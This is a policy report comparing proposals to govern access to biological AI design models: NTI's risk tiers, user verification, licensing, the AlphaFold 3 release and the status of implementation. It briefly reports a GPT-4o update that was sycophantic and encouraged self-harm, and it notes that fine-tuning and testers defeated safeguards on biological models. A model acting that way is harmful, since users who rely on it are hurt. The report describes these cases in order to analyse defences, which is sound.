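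**A reason to use the model.** The developer confirms the user's identity more firmly, through a phone call, video call or government-issued document. It also checks that the user belongs to the scientific community, for example through publications, conferences or an ORCID record (a registered identifier for researchers). For someone at a company, a relevant company mission may be enough. The user should also complete training on preventing misuse, if a course exists.

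The developer confirms that the user has a specific project by looking at grant documents, checking that the user's institution supports or oversees the project, or contacting a colleague who knows about it.

The second set deals mostly with identity and scientific standing, despite its name. A user with a good publication record could apparently pass without explaining what they would use the model for. Only the third set tests the user's purpose, and it applies only to people who want the full version of a level 4 model.

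The checks are modelled on those used by companies that make synthetic DNA. The affiliation check resembles their check for harmless orders, and the stricter checks resemble those for orders that look like part of a pathogen or toxin. For the latter, the companies often also ask for documents about the institution and a signed approval from its biosafety officer, which is more than Carter and Butchello propose for any model. Carter and Butchello argue that lighter checks are justified because a model doesn't supply physical material.

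These checks should stop people who are anonymous or lie about where they work, but they are much weaker against a real scientist with harmful intentions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats insiders as a distinct risk because they can get past verification and monitoring. Contacting one of the user's colleagues about the project may help a little, since the user would then have to deceive someone who understands the work.

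### Licences and further sharing

A verified user could still give the full model to someone who hasn't passed the checks, so Carter and Butchello also suggest licence terms for each level. A level 1 model can have an ordinary open-source licence, such as the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the software as long as they include the copyright notice and licence text. Users may share a level 2 model only with others who meet the affiliation criteria, and may not share level 3 or 4 models at all.

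For the two higher levels, Carter and Butchello suggest asking for a signature, since people tend to click through online terms without reading them. A developer could also keep the weights on protected computers where approved users can work with them but not download them. If the model has built-in safeguards, the licence could require users to leave them in place.

The level 2 terms leave much of the checking to users, because anyone who passes the model on has to judge the recipient. A licence won't stop someone who is already planning a serious crime, but it may make universities more careful with their copies, and it gives the developer grounds to act against anyone who leaks one. Protected computers are a stronger safeguard because they don't rely on users' promises, but they cost more to run.

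### The argument against opening riskier models

The main argument for managed access is that nobody can recall published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for general-purpose AI. After OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it had published the weights and people were downloading the model more than three million times a month.

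Developers also cannot rely on safeguards that come with the weights. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning can defeat any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make defeating it laborious. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes weight locking, a method that makes it harder to restore abilities the developer left out of a genome model. Attackers who knew about the method still recovered some of those abilities. Researchers who helped develop weight locking wrote the review, and they recommend the method only as a supplement to other controls.

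The review also argues that biological models need outside controls more than chatbots do, because a protein or genome model cannot judge a user's intent or refuse a request. Safety therefore depends on filtering the training data, screening the output, locking the weights and controlling access. According to the review, access control is the most important of these, because developers can monitor use, screen output and exclude users only while they still control the model.

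This is true of the model itself, but a hosted service can refuse requests. NTI's 2024 paper proposed software that would automatically check inputs and outputs and flag or reject the risky ones. Such software can only recognise sequences, so a vaccine researcher and an attacker who submitted the same viral protein would get the same response. The host could tell them apart only by knowing something about who they were, which is probably the best argument for checking users as well as requests.

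A wrong decision to restrict a model can be reversed, unlike a wrong decision to publish it. How much weight this difference deserves depends on how much harm the restriction does in the meantime. None of this establishes that a particular model is dangerous enough to restrict. The review itself leaves open whether releasing a model adds to what an attacker could already do with published sequences and search tools.

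### AlphaFold 3 and the loss of reproducibility

Scientists' reaction to AlphaFold 3 gives some idea of how restricted access can hinder research. When *Nature* published the model in May 2024, people outside the company could use it only through a web server. Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, who reviewed the paper for the journal, had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). In a protest letter quoted in Seadle's *Should AI code be available for reviewers?*, scientists complained that the server allowed only ten predictions a day, too few to verify the paper's broad claims or to use the predictions on a large scale.

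The reasons for the restriction were mixed. The company first said that a web server struck the right balance between research access and its commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. In *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece first published by Undark, Johnson reported that *Nature*'s editor-in-chief appeared to cite biosecurity and ethical concerns. Johnson thought that if security was the concern, the company should have said so directly and the journal should have insisted on a partial release, which would have let scientists assess the model without helping bad actors reproduce it quickly. His suggestion fits the NTI framework well, since Carter and Butchello think that the code alone may be enough to judge a developer's contribution.

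On 11 November 2024, Google DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, announced the release of AlphaFold 3's code and weights for academic use. The code now has a permissive licence, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* repository, but Google DeepMind still decides who gets the weights.

Applicants for the *AlphaFold 3* weights fill in a Google DeepMind form with their name, country, organisational email address and affiliation, and a web page confirming that the organisation exists. They must agree to use the model only for non-commercial work and not to share the weights outside their organisation. Each copy contains an identifier linked to the application, and the company may keep a record of the user for an extended period to investigate breaches. Boston University tells its researchers to expect a reply within a few hours to a few days. HKU tells its users that each of them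 must request and download a personal copy to comply with the terms.

These checks are close to NTI's affiliation check, with a licence almost as strict as the one for levels 3 and 4. The form does not ask about the applicant's project. AlphaFold 3 shows that a large company can register the users of a popular model without making them wait long. It is weak evidence on whether registration prevents misuse, because access depends mainly on whether the use is commercial. University researchers can get the weights without giving a reason, but even a trustworthy scientist at a drug company can't.

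### Openness and accessibility

Carter and Butchello respond to the complaint that managed access reduces openness by distinguishing openness from accessibility. Public weights are useful only to people with suitable computers and the skill to run the model and interpret its output. An API supplies the computers and reduces the skill needed, so a closed model on a well-designed website may reach more people than an open one. Several interviewees cited Galaxy, a platform that lets biologists use bioinformatics tools through a web browser.

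Access through a hosted server suits a biologist who wants a prediction and has no programmer to help. It is not much use to someone who wants to find out why the model makes mistakes or to build a better one. The AlphaFold 3 server was accessible in Carter and Butchello's sense, but it allowed only ten predictions a day, too few for scientists to test the AlphaFold 3 paper's claims. Casper and colleagues point out that open weights also help safety research, since outsiders can study a model without the developer's permission.

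Carter and Butchello partly accept this. They say developers should treat transparency, reproducibility, peer review and further development as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible. A qualified researcher could therefore obtain the weights even of a level 4 model to check a published result. Such researchers would lose the freedom to publish a modified version for everyone, and researchers who fail the checks would lose more.

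EvolutionaryScale tried to satisfy both groups with ESM3-open, the smaller public version of ESM3. Whether the NTI table would allow the open release depends on the smaller model's risk level. As a broad protein model, it would probably start at level 2, where people who want the weights have to register. ESM3 has produced a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one, and Carter and Butchello say that confirmed designs so different from nature may justify a higher level. The company removed sensitive data from the training set, but this is a weak reason for lowering the rating to level 1, because *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that testers often got ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins anyway.

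### Journals and the screening study

Journals can make managed access difficult even for a developer who wants it. Most scientific journals and many funders require authors to make their data and tools openly available, and several organisations in NTI's case studies had to negotiate with publishers over what they could hold back. One US national laboratory, which had restricted access to its epidemic model, found that very few journals would publish results from a model that readers couldn't examine.

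Wittmann and colleagues' study of DNA screening is the best precedent for a compromise. The team had data and software that could help other scientists improve screening but also help someone evade it. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to publish. Some of those consulted wanted full transparency so that others could reproduce and extend the work, while others urged restraint.

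The team settled on tiers of material, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. The non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) now administers them. Researchers tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved users sign an agreement that includes a promise to keep the material confidential. IBBIS can declassify material once the risk has fallen. If IBBIS had to close, another trusted organisation would take over.

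*Science* accepted the arrangement, and as far as Microsoft knows, it was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access to hazardous information. However, Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme in perpetuity, which few academic groups could afford. The material also interests mainly a small community of screening specialists, so a committee can review each request individually. It might not keep up with requests for a popular protein design model.

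### What six organisations told NTI

Carter and Butchello first interviewed people at six organisations that had introduced or considered managed access. They then interviewed 15 other people about an early version of the framework, circulated a full draft, and held an online workshop on 24 September 2025. More than 30 experts contributed in all, including Ian Haydon of the Institute for Protein Design and Jassi Pannu, who had worked on the proposed limits on pathogen data.

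| Organisation | What it holds | Who can have access |
|---|---|---|
| Small international organisation | Data and a tool from a study of DNA screening | Considering tiers based on identity, affiliation and reason, with a signed agreement |
| Small foundation | Datasets for training biological models | Partners who ask by email, mostly people it already knows |
| US national laboratory working on biodefence | Datasets, design models, and models linked to experiments | Anyone for the published items, vetted partners for the design models, and supervised visitors for the models linked to experiments |
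| International vaccine collaboration | Databases and models on viruses | Still working out rules for its partners and future users |
| Funder and developer of models for health research | Databases and foundation models | Anyone for some smaller models; considering an API and academic credentials for others |
| US national laboratory working on epidemics | A detailed model of epidemics in the United States | Nobody outside; staff run scenarios and brief federal agencies |

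The organisations' motives varied, as did their access arrangements. The foundation restricts access mainly so that the scientists who contribute data can publish or apply for patents first. The vaccine collaboration has to consider export controls, human genetic data and intellectual property as well as biosecurity. Several organisations wanted standard licences to save time and legal fees, because they combine data and tools from many outside sources, each with its own terms. One interviewee described a biological model as simply a condensed form of its training data, which implies that restricting a dataset makes little sense if anyone can download a model trained on it.

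The case studies are good evidence of what makes managed access difficult but much weaker evidence that it works, because three of the six organisations had not yet settled their arrangements and the others dealt mainly with people they knew or could supervise. None described screening large numbers of strangers for security reasons. All six had at least considered managed access, so the case studies also leave out developers who reject it on principle.

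### Fairness, privacy and cost

Legitimacy checks tend to favour people at well-known, well-funded institutions. A researcher at a new institute in a poorer country may have few publications, no institutional email address and no colleague the developer recognises. Carter and Butchello treat this as a central concern, and several interviewees asked for flexible criteria. One wanted a person to make the decision, because an automated check can't assess an unusual explanation. Another stressed that access should be free or cheap for every legitimate user.

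Carter and Butchello also want hosts to apply their criteria consistently and be able to defend their decisions, but both get harder as flexibility leads staff to make more exceptions. A malicious user could also exploit the leniency that helps an unknown but honest scientist. One solution is to accept several kinds of evidence and publish the list, so that applicants know what will count. The AlphaFold 3 form does some of this by accepting a LinkedIn page from an organisation without a website, but Google DeepMind grants access at its "sole discretion", which gives a rejected applicant few grounds to contest the decision.

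An API reduces the unfairness, because the checks are lighter and the user doesn't need an expensive computer. But it lets the host see what each researcher is working on. One interviewee said some scientists might not want to identify themselves in case their research interests made them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. Others thought researchers abroad might have difficulty joining a platform run by the US government. A host could ease these concerns by keeping identities separate from queries and limiting how long it stores them, although it would then have less information to use in an investigation.

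Managed access also requires money for computers, lawyers and staff to check users. The national laboratories said they could manage, but the smaller organisations worried about the cost. Even a simple registration system can lapse at a university when the person running it leaves. Curtis and colleagues had raised the same objection on behalf of academic developers.

Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for hosting and for shared platforms that would check users on behalf of many developers. Some platforms would serve an existing community, such as one funder's partners. Their operators would already know most of the users, so these platforms would suit models at levels 3 and 4. Independent platforms would suit lower-risk models, because many similar tools compete and users would like to compare them. They would attract developers and users mainly by making their work easier, since people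 are less likely to join a service that only adds checks.

Some of the necessary services already exist. Hugging Face, the largest general platform for sharing AI models, lets developers require registration and a licence agreement, and companies such as Neurosnap and Tamarind Bio host biological models commercially. None of them was set up to prevent biological misuse. In January 2026, NTI said it would look into building its own platform with technical partners.

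### When a similar model is already open

Restricting a model does little if people can get an equivalent elsewhere, and it can encourage others to build one. A month after *Nature* published AlphaFold 3, *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?* (Callaway, 2024) reported that researchers were trying to make fully accessible versions. Managed access had at most delayed open alternatives, which would have no checks on users.

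Developers also do not seem to restrict the riskier models more than the others at present. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites the Global Risk Index, in which 82.5% of the 57 leading tools had at least one open-source component and a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities did not correlate with its accessibility. A developer who follows the NTI table may therefore face competitors who publish similar models openly and gain more users and citations by doing so. The only remedy Carter and Butchello propose is for funders and governments to reward managed access once it is better established.

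This objection is strongest for models built with public data and well-known methods, because many groups can reproduce these models. It is weaker for a model trained on new laboratory measurements that only its developer has, because a competitor would first have to repeat the experiments. Such models are also the most likely to reach level 4 on NTI's scale. A developer with limited money for checking users should spend it on these models first, and should protect the measurements at least as well as the weights.

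## Where the proposals agree and differ

None of the three proposals provides oversight across a model's whole life cycle. The table lists each proposal's measures for the six stages.

| Stage | Protein designers' statement (2024) | National Academies (2025) | Carter and Butchello for NTI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and funding | Scientists refrain from research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse | Federal agencies fund research on infectious agents, public datasets and new biological models. Nothing on reviewing a model project | Developers estimate the risk level before training and plan for an API if it will probably be 3 or 4. Funders help pay for hosting |
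| Data collection | Nothing specific | The Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute track what data exist. Research agencies pay for more public data | Nothing on collecting data, though new experimental data can raise a model's level |
| Training and evaluation | Scientists keep evaluating their own software and help improve the methods | The Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute evaluate new capabilities, possibly in a sandbox | Developers assign a risk level, ideally with biosecurity experts |
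| Release | Scientists start from openness and limit access where meaningful risks remain unresolved | Nothing | Developers and platforms give everyone the full model only at level 1, and check who receives the rest |
| Use | Scientists report concerning practices and help in outbreaks | Agencies watch for attempts to enhance pathogens. A public–private partnership supplies AI tools in an emergency | API hosts check users and monitor requests |
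| Physical production | Scientists buy DNA only from companies that screen orders, and help improve screening | More research on screening | Nothing on DNA orders. Models linked to laboratory robots may need extra oversight |

### What each group can control

The proposals differ mostly because they were written for different readers. The protein designers were making promises for themselves, and scientists control their own software and DNA orders. The National Academies' committee was advising federal agencies, which pay for much of the data and can monitor a whole field but don't decide how a university releases a model. Carter and Butchello wrote mainly for the developers and hosting platforms that make that decision.

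A policy paper, *AI and biosecurity* (2024), called the protein designers' statement a "crucial first step" and highlighted its two strongest stages, evaluation before release and the purchase of screened DNA. This assessment is slightly generous because the statement merely suggests evaluating models before release.

Planning gets the least attention, and other lists of safeguards also leave it out. NTI's *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI-Bio Capabilities* (2024) starts with data collection. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper by Rivera (2025) for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, is the closest thing to a published comparison of these approaches. It divides a model's development into five stages, from data preparation to deployment. Carter and Butchello's short passage on planning is useful because a project is easiest to change at that stage. For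 example, a team that expects to need an API can ask for the money in its grant application.

None of the proposals explains what to do about a model that turns out to be dangerous after its developer has published the weights. Signatories promise to keep evaluating their software, so they might discover the danger, as might a government agency. By then, the remaining options are mostly at the physical production stage, such as warning companies that make DNA.

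Emergencies are another gap, but only in NTI's framework. Carter and Butchello want vaccine researchers to have access, but they don't describe a faster way to grant it during an outbreak. The signatories promise to support the response to outbreaks. The National Academies committee recommended a partnership that the government could activate quickly to provide AI tools and computing power. It would be modelled partly on Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines.

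### How NTI's 2024 paper connects the proposals

NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* came out in November 2024, eight months after the protein designers' statement and four months before the National Academies' report. It drew on a workshop and interviews with more than 20 people. The participants included Lynda Stuart, co-chair of the National Academies' committee, and Samuel Curtis of Rosetta Commons.

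NTI welcomed the protein designers' statement as a way to build awareness and norms, but said its implementation details "still need to be developed". It then called for two written frameworks, one for managing access to models and one for newly generated data. Carter and Butchello wrote the model framework themselves. The data tiers proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues serve much the same purpose as the data framework.

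Carter and Butchello also present their framework as a follow-up to the protein designers' statement. They cite the statement as evidence that many developers have committed to addressing risks, but say these developers have had few resources for identifying risky models and deciding what to do about them. NTI's risk levels can therefore be read as one possible definition of the "meaningful" risk that the statement left undefined.

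The 2024 paper also covers technical safeguards during training, which the three main proposals largely leave out. A developer could train a model to give good designs for harmless requests and nonsense for risky ones. Another method, selective prediction, adds a component that determines when the model should give no answer. Both methods require someone to first list what the model should avoid. NTI found no consensus on what to include in such a list, and a detailed one might help an attacker.

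Many of the experts NTI consulted doubted that leaving data out of training would work, because these models are meant to perform well on tasks they have never seen. The developers of OpenFold, an open version of AlphaFold 2, had removed broad groups of protein shapes from its training data and found only a limited effect on its ability to predict them. The later study that removed all viral proteins found larger effects, so the experts' doubts may have been too broad.

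NTI's most distinctive idea was to attach a signed record to each design. The design software would list which tool produced the design, what data went in and which edits the user made, then sign the record cryptographically so that any change could be detected. A customer could send the record with a DNA order to help the company assess an unfamiliar sequence. The experts broadly supported this, partly because scientists could also use the records to track and credit each other's designs.

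Such a record would link the use of a model to physical production, which none of the three main proposals does. It would be voluntary at first, and someone running an openly released model could delete the code that creates it. A missing record would therefore mean little until most honest customers sent one. NTI proposed a trial to find out whether DNA companies could interpret the records and whether a user could hide a harmful purpose among other design instructions.

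### A model that designs gene therapy viruses

Suppose a university laboratory builds NTI's example of a level 3 model, one that designs gene therapy vectors that can evade existing immunity.

Carter and Butchello would let the laboratory offer an API to anyone with a relevant affiliation, but would let it give the weights only to people who passed stricter checks and agreed not to share them.

Under the protein designers' statement, the laboratory would evaluate the model and consider whether releasing it would add to existing risks. It could argue that the risk is meaningful, because immune evasion is a worrying ability in almost any virus, or that the risk is small, because the vector cannot replicate by itself and the model works only for that vector. The statement would favour publishing the weights with a note on benefits and risks, unless the laboratory found a meaningful risk and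 did not resolve it, in which case it would favour limiting access.

The National Academies committee's if-then strategy would probably not apply, because a better gene therapy vector fits none of its four conditions well. These conditions are only examples, so the agencies could add immune evasion to the list. Even then, the agencies would have to act, and the laboratory could still release the model as it liked.

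Depending on which proposal people followed, the same laboratory might restrict the weights, publish them, or never be contacted. NTI's answer would burden researchers little in this case. Most gene therapy researchers work at institutions that are easy to check, though they would lose the freedom to share modified versions of the model. But the benefit is uncertain, because Carter and Butchello themselves expect the model to be of little use for other viruses. Their misuse scenarios for vector design involve viruses with significant potential for harm, and this virus has little. The level 3 rating seems to depend more on the kind of ability the model has than on a likely route to harm.

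When a laboratory considers the risk may matter as much as the rule it follows. The statement allows a laboratory to wait until the model is finished, but by then it may have no money left for an API. In practice, it would have to either publish the weights or keep the model to itself, and academics are under pressure to publish.

### A broad model that nobody has validated

If a company trained a foundation model on a huge, diverse collection of protein sequences and had not tested any of the model's designs in a laboratory, NTI would rate the model at level 2. Anyone could then use it through an API but would have to register to get the weights.

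A signatory of the protein designers' statement would evaluate the model too, but would have trouble deciding what to test because people could use it for so many purposes. If the evaluation found no risks, the weights would by default be open for anyone to download. None of the National Academies' examples would clearly apply to a protein model of this kind.

If the company trains the model on genomes, the committee's fourth condition becomes relevant, because it covers a model that could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate. Nobody would know whether the model met this condition until somebody tested its designs, as King and colleagues did with bacteriophages. NTI's rating stays at level 2, because Carter and Butchello's example covers both kinds of sequence. The statement's promise to evaluate "our protein design software" might not cover a genome model if read literally,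 although a conscientious signatory would presumably evaluate one anyway.

NTI would check users of the gene therapy model more strictly than users of the genome model. Under the National Academies' triggers, officials would not study the gene therapy model but might study the genome model. NTI's examples put more weight on a specific ability relevant to misuse, while the National Academies committee mainly looked for developments that could lead to an epidemic or pandemic. A broad genome model is closer to such a development than a better vector is, so someone whose priority was preventing pandemics would probably watch the genome model first.

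If laboratory tests later showed that the genome model's designs worked, all three proposals would support reviewing it again, but the developer's options would depend on how it had released the model. With an API, the host could tighten the checks. With registered downloads, the developer could at least contact those who received the first copies. With open weights, it could neither restrict access nor contact the recipients. This is a good argument for registration at level 2, even though registration does little to stop a determined attacker.

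### Open or restricted by default

The protein designers and NTI both want most biological models to be widely available and would restrict the riskiest. They disagree about models whose risk is unknown. The protein designers favour publication, whereas under NTI's framework uncertainty about a broad model can be enough to require registration.

In practice, the biggest disagreement is over level 2. Carter and Butchello expect fewer models at levels 3 and 4 than at the lower levels, and a level 4 model would often have risks that a signatory would also want to limit. Level 2 includes the broad foundation models that many researchers build on. Registration takes a user only a few minutes, but the limits on sharing could complicate every model built from the original weights.

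*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, written by an academic who serves on promotion committees at the University of Virginia, describes another obstacle. Promotion committees took years to recognise open-source software as a contribution to science, and most would not give similar credit for a managed release. A young researcher who followed NTI's advice could therefore have a weaker case for promotion than one who published everything. Universities could fix this without waiting for a government or a journal, if they were willing.

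### Who judges, and what they judge

The protein designers rely on the scientist who built the model for oversight, and NTI relies on the developer and whoever hosts the model. The National Academies' committee assigns oversight to government agencies, which have less of a stake in any particular model but see it later and less directly.

The proposals don't give developers, agencies and platforms a way to share warnings. The statement says signatories should disclose any serious risk their evaluations find to "appropriate audiences", which it doesn't name. The agencies in the if-then strategy would want this information, but the committee didn't recommend a way for developers to report it. A platform that caught a user behaving suspiciously might call the police, as a few of NTI's interviewees suggested, but it would have no established way to warn other platforms. A shared contact point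 for such reports would help all three proposals without requiring anyone to restrict a model.

The groups also assess different things. Developers use NTI's scale to rate a single model. The protein designers also assess individual models, but compare each with existing risks. The National Academies' committee looked at the whole field, including datasets not yet used for training. Watching the field is the best way to notice small advances that together become dangerous, but it gives little help to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

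None of the three proposals uses computing power to decide which models need attention, though the US government once did. A 2023 executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological data with more than 10²³ computing operations. Rivera points out that this rule would have covered AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures and took 1.38 × 10²³ operations, but not RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins and took 2.14 × 10²⁰, about 1/645 as many. Rivera considers the ability to design new proteins potentially more hazardous than the ability to predict structures.

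### How dangerous current models are

The groups agree more about present danger than their recommendations suggest. The protein designers wrote in 2024 that the benefits of current protein design technology "far outweigh the potential for harm". A year later, the National Academies committee treated toxins as a present but local threat and engineered pandemics as a possible future one. NTI had likewise described evasion of DNA screening as a near-term risk and more virulent or transmissible pathogens as a long-term concern.

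The proposals disagree more sharply over whether to act before these questions are settled. Rivera argues that managed access is "not the most appropriate control" for current models. Without detailed accounts of who might misuse a model and how, he says, nobody can tell which models to restrict, who should manage them or who should have access. He shares Curtis and colleagues' worry about the burden on academic groups, and adds that developers may not be equipped to judge which applicants are trustworthy. In the meantime, he argues, restrictions would probably hinder legitimate research more than they would improve security.

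Rivera wrote four months before Carter and Butchello published their framework, which answers some of his questions. They say which kinds of model to restrict and suggest how to check users. But they offer only a rough way to assign risk levels, so his main complaint still applies. It is a strong objection to requiring small laboratories to run level 4 checks, but a weaker one to simple registration. Carter and Butchello list him among the experts who contributed to their project, though they say their recommendations don't necessarily represent every participant's view.

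Rivera doesn't think developers should rely on DNA screening instead. At the January 2025 workshop on carrying out the commitments, several protein designers argued that finding a design that works takes extensive laboratory testing. Rivera agrees that this is true of current models, but expects designs from better models to need less testing. He also argues that identifying a threat while it is still a design is more effective than waiting until someone has produced it.

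### Conflicts and differences of scope

The proposals differ largely in scope, and one laboratory could follow all of them for many models. It could sign the protein designers' statement, use NTI's scale to decide which risks are meaningful, offer its riskier models through an API, and buy its DNA from companies that screen orders. The Defense Department could meanwhile watch for new datasets without asking the laboratory to do anything. The statement's signatories also agree to follow their governments' commitments on responsible AI, so a new legal requirement would not contradict the statement.

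Three conflicts would remain. A signatory who finds no meaningful risk in a level 2 model has to choose between open weights and registration. The National Academies' committee wants public money to produce public data, whereas NTI wants a framework for controlling access to some of the new data. NTI also wants developers to start managing access with a rough scale, whereas Rivera would develop better assessments first. More evidence about models' capabilities would help with all three, but it would not settle how much openness to give up for a given reduction in risk.

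Rivera proposes combining parts of all three approaches. Federal agencies would work with scientists and companies to define capabilities of concern, starting with examples like those of the National Academies' committee, and set a threshold for each. A federally funded project likely to cross a threshold would need one review before funding and another before release. The Commerce Department could require private developers to report such models and submit them for testing. National laboratories would provide computers for models that needed restricted access, which would remove much of the cost that worries academic developers.

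This would require a small number of projects to pass a review if they met the committee's triggers, and would give funders a definite role at the planning stage. It would also make the protein designers' voluntary evaluation mandatory for the models of greatest concern. However, Rivera wanted to add the reviews to the 2024 US policy on dual-use research, which the government has since replaced with one that does not cover most purely computational work. The agencies would also have to write the thresholds, which the National Academies' committee had already left to them.

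## What has been put into practice

The three documents contain proposals for different groups: protein designers, two US agencies, and the developers, hosts and funders of models. Four grades describe how much each group has put into practice.

- Done: a public source shows that the people concerned have carried out the request.
- Partly done: only some of them have acted, or they have carried out only part of the request.
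- Promised: they have announced that they will act.
- No public evidence found: a search of public sources turned up no sign of action.

The last grade does not mean "not done", because a company can test a model without telling anyone, and people who hold a secure meeting have good reason not to advertise it. Calling something "not done" requires direct evidence. For example, Congress has passed no law giving agencies broad powers over AI, in biology or in general, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on 16 November.

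### Evaluations by the protein designers

In commitment 5 of the 2024 statement, signatories promised to keep evaluating their own software. *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, compiled by two contributors to an online forum (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025), collects between 10 and 20 statements and practices from developers of biological design tools and other AI models, and labels what each developer has done. One label is for evaluating a model's dual-use risk, and another is for publishing the tests or results. AlphaFold 3 has the first label but not the second. A developer can therefore meet commitment 5 without giving outsiders any way to check the evaluation.

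Some signatories' models have published results. The signatories include Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu, who helped lead the development of Evo 2, and Neil Thomas of EvolutionaryScale. The Evo 2 team reported how the model performed on the viruses excluded from its training data, and EvolutionaryScale published its comparison of ESM3 versions. These cases justify a grade of "partly done". Nobody can work out from the repository what share of the 186 signatories have done the same, because it lists tools, and only those whose developers had said or done something about biosecurity. Those developers are probably more careful than most. In their *Science* paper, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that developers sometimes release new biological models "without conducting basic safety assessments", as quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026).

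Not every organisation whose staff signed the statement seems to have changed what it says in public. In its 2026 policy, *Responsible Use of AI*, the drug company Generate:Biomedicines notes that several of its senior staff signed as individuals. It promises to keep assessing best practices but does not mention evaluating models before release. This is weak evidence, since a one-page policy leaves out most of what a company does.

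David Baker, probably the best-known signatory, is one of two lead scientific directors of AI BioDesign, a Seattle programme announced on 3 September 2026. Its models will propose biological designs, scientists will build and test them on a large scale, and the results will feed back into the models. The partners promise to share the models, datasets and laboratory methods openly, according to the Fund for Science and Technology's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence* (2026). The announcement does not mention biosecurity or evaluation.

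The plan is consistent with the protein designers' preference for openness. It fits less well with NTI's scale, because the new laboratory data could raise a model's risk level. But the programme's examples are products such as cancer treatments and enzymes that break down plastic, not pathogens, so most of its models would probably stay at a low level. The programme is also new enough that its directors could still plan evaluations before the first model is finished.

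### Regular, secure meetings

Under Commitment 7, signatories agree to review capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings. The clearest example is the January 2025 workshop in Washington. According to Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025), it took place the day after a public event, whose recordings are online.

One workshop is not a regular series, and the recommended actions that Rivera and colleagues published that June, fifteen months after the statement's launch, still included setting up regular forums. Signatories may have met since without announcing it, and outsiders might never hear of meetings as secure as the commitment requires. A short public note that a meeting had taken place would therefore be useful, even if the discussion stayed private.

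### Conferences and journals

Some scientific conferences already ask authors about misuse. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has authors complete a checklist on which they state whether their paper describes safeguards for any data or models with a high risk of misuse.

Guo and Henao (2026), in *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, answered "N/A". Their model learns from measurements of gene activity in single cells and helps to tell cell types apart. They explained that it does not design biological sequences and that they did not believe it posed substantial misuse risks. This answer is reasonable for their model, though a single paper can't show how other authors respond. Authors assess their own models, and the guidelines define "N/A" as meaning that the paper poses no such risks, so authors who see no danger can say so without running a test.

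The NeurIPS checklist is more compatible with managed access than many journals' policies are. NeurIPS does not require authors to release code, but it does want other researchers to have some way to reproduce or verify the results. For closed models, the guidelines give access limited "to registered users" as an acceptable example. A developer who followed NTI's advice on a level 2 model could therefore publish there without asking for an exception. Journals had no common approach in April 2025, when NTI told the National Academies workshop *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025) that agreeing on a policy with journals and less traditional publishers was still a key need.

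### The US AI Safety Institute under a new name

The National Academies' committee wanted the Department of Defense and the U.S. AI Safety Institute to develop its if-then strategy. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is still part of NIST. Before it was renamed, it asked developers how they dealt with the safety of chemical and biological models (Rosetta Commons, 2025), and Curtis and colleagues were among those who replied.

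CAISI currently focuses on the most capable AI systems of any kind. The US government's AI Action Plan assigns it to lead evaluations of these systems for national security risks, with help from agencies with biology expertise, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind before release, according to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI's news page on the NIST website also lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a general-purpose model with public weights.

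None of this amounts to the strategy the committee proposed. The committee left chatbots out of its study, and it wanted officials to track biological datasets as well as models. The agreement with Google DeepMind could in principle extend to AlphaFold, but CAISI said the agreement was for assessing "frontier AI capabilities" in general. Still, CAISI has paid SecureBio, an organisation that writes biological threat evaluations for AI, and experience commissioning such tests for chatbots could help the centre set thresholds for genome models.

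It is harder to judge whether the Defense Department has adopted a strategy, thresholds or benchmarks. Finding out would require searching its contracts and budget documents, and some of the relevant work may be classified. This report does not grade the if-then strategy because "No public evidence found" would be unfair without such a search.

### NTI's risk tiers and platform

In January 2026, NTI said only that it would explore building a platform for managed access. A month later its adviser, Yassif, wrote that NTI would next "establish a clearly defined set of risk tiers" and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access in practice.

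As of 31 August, neither the tiers nor the platform appeared among the 2026 activities on NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page, which listed only surveys of new developments in the field. Web searches found no published version of either. The forum is only one of NTI's projects, so the work may well be under way. Six months is also a short time to define tiers, given that Carter and Butchello had just acknowledged that there was no established way to assign them.

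Yassif describes more progress on technical safeguards. NTI has been developing a metadata standard for AI-designed sequences, which builds on its 2024 suggestion of design records. It has also worked on a screening method to guard against misuse of design tools. Both could help even with models whose weights are public, provided honest customers and DNA companies adopt them.

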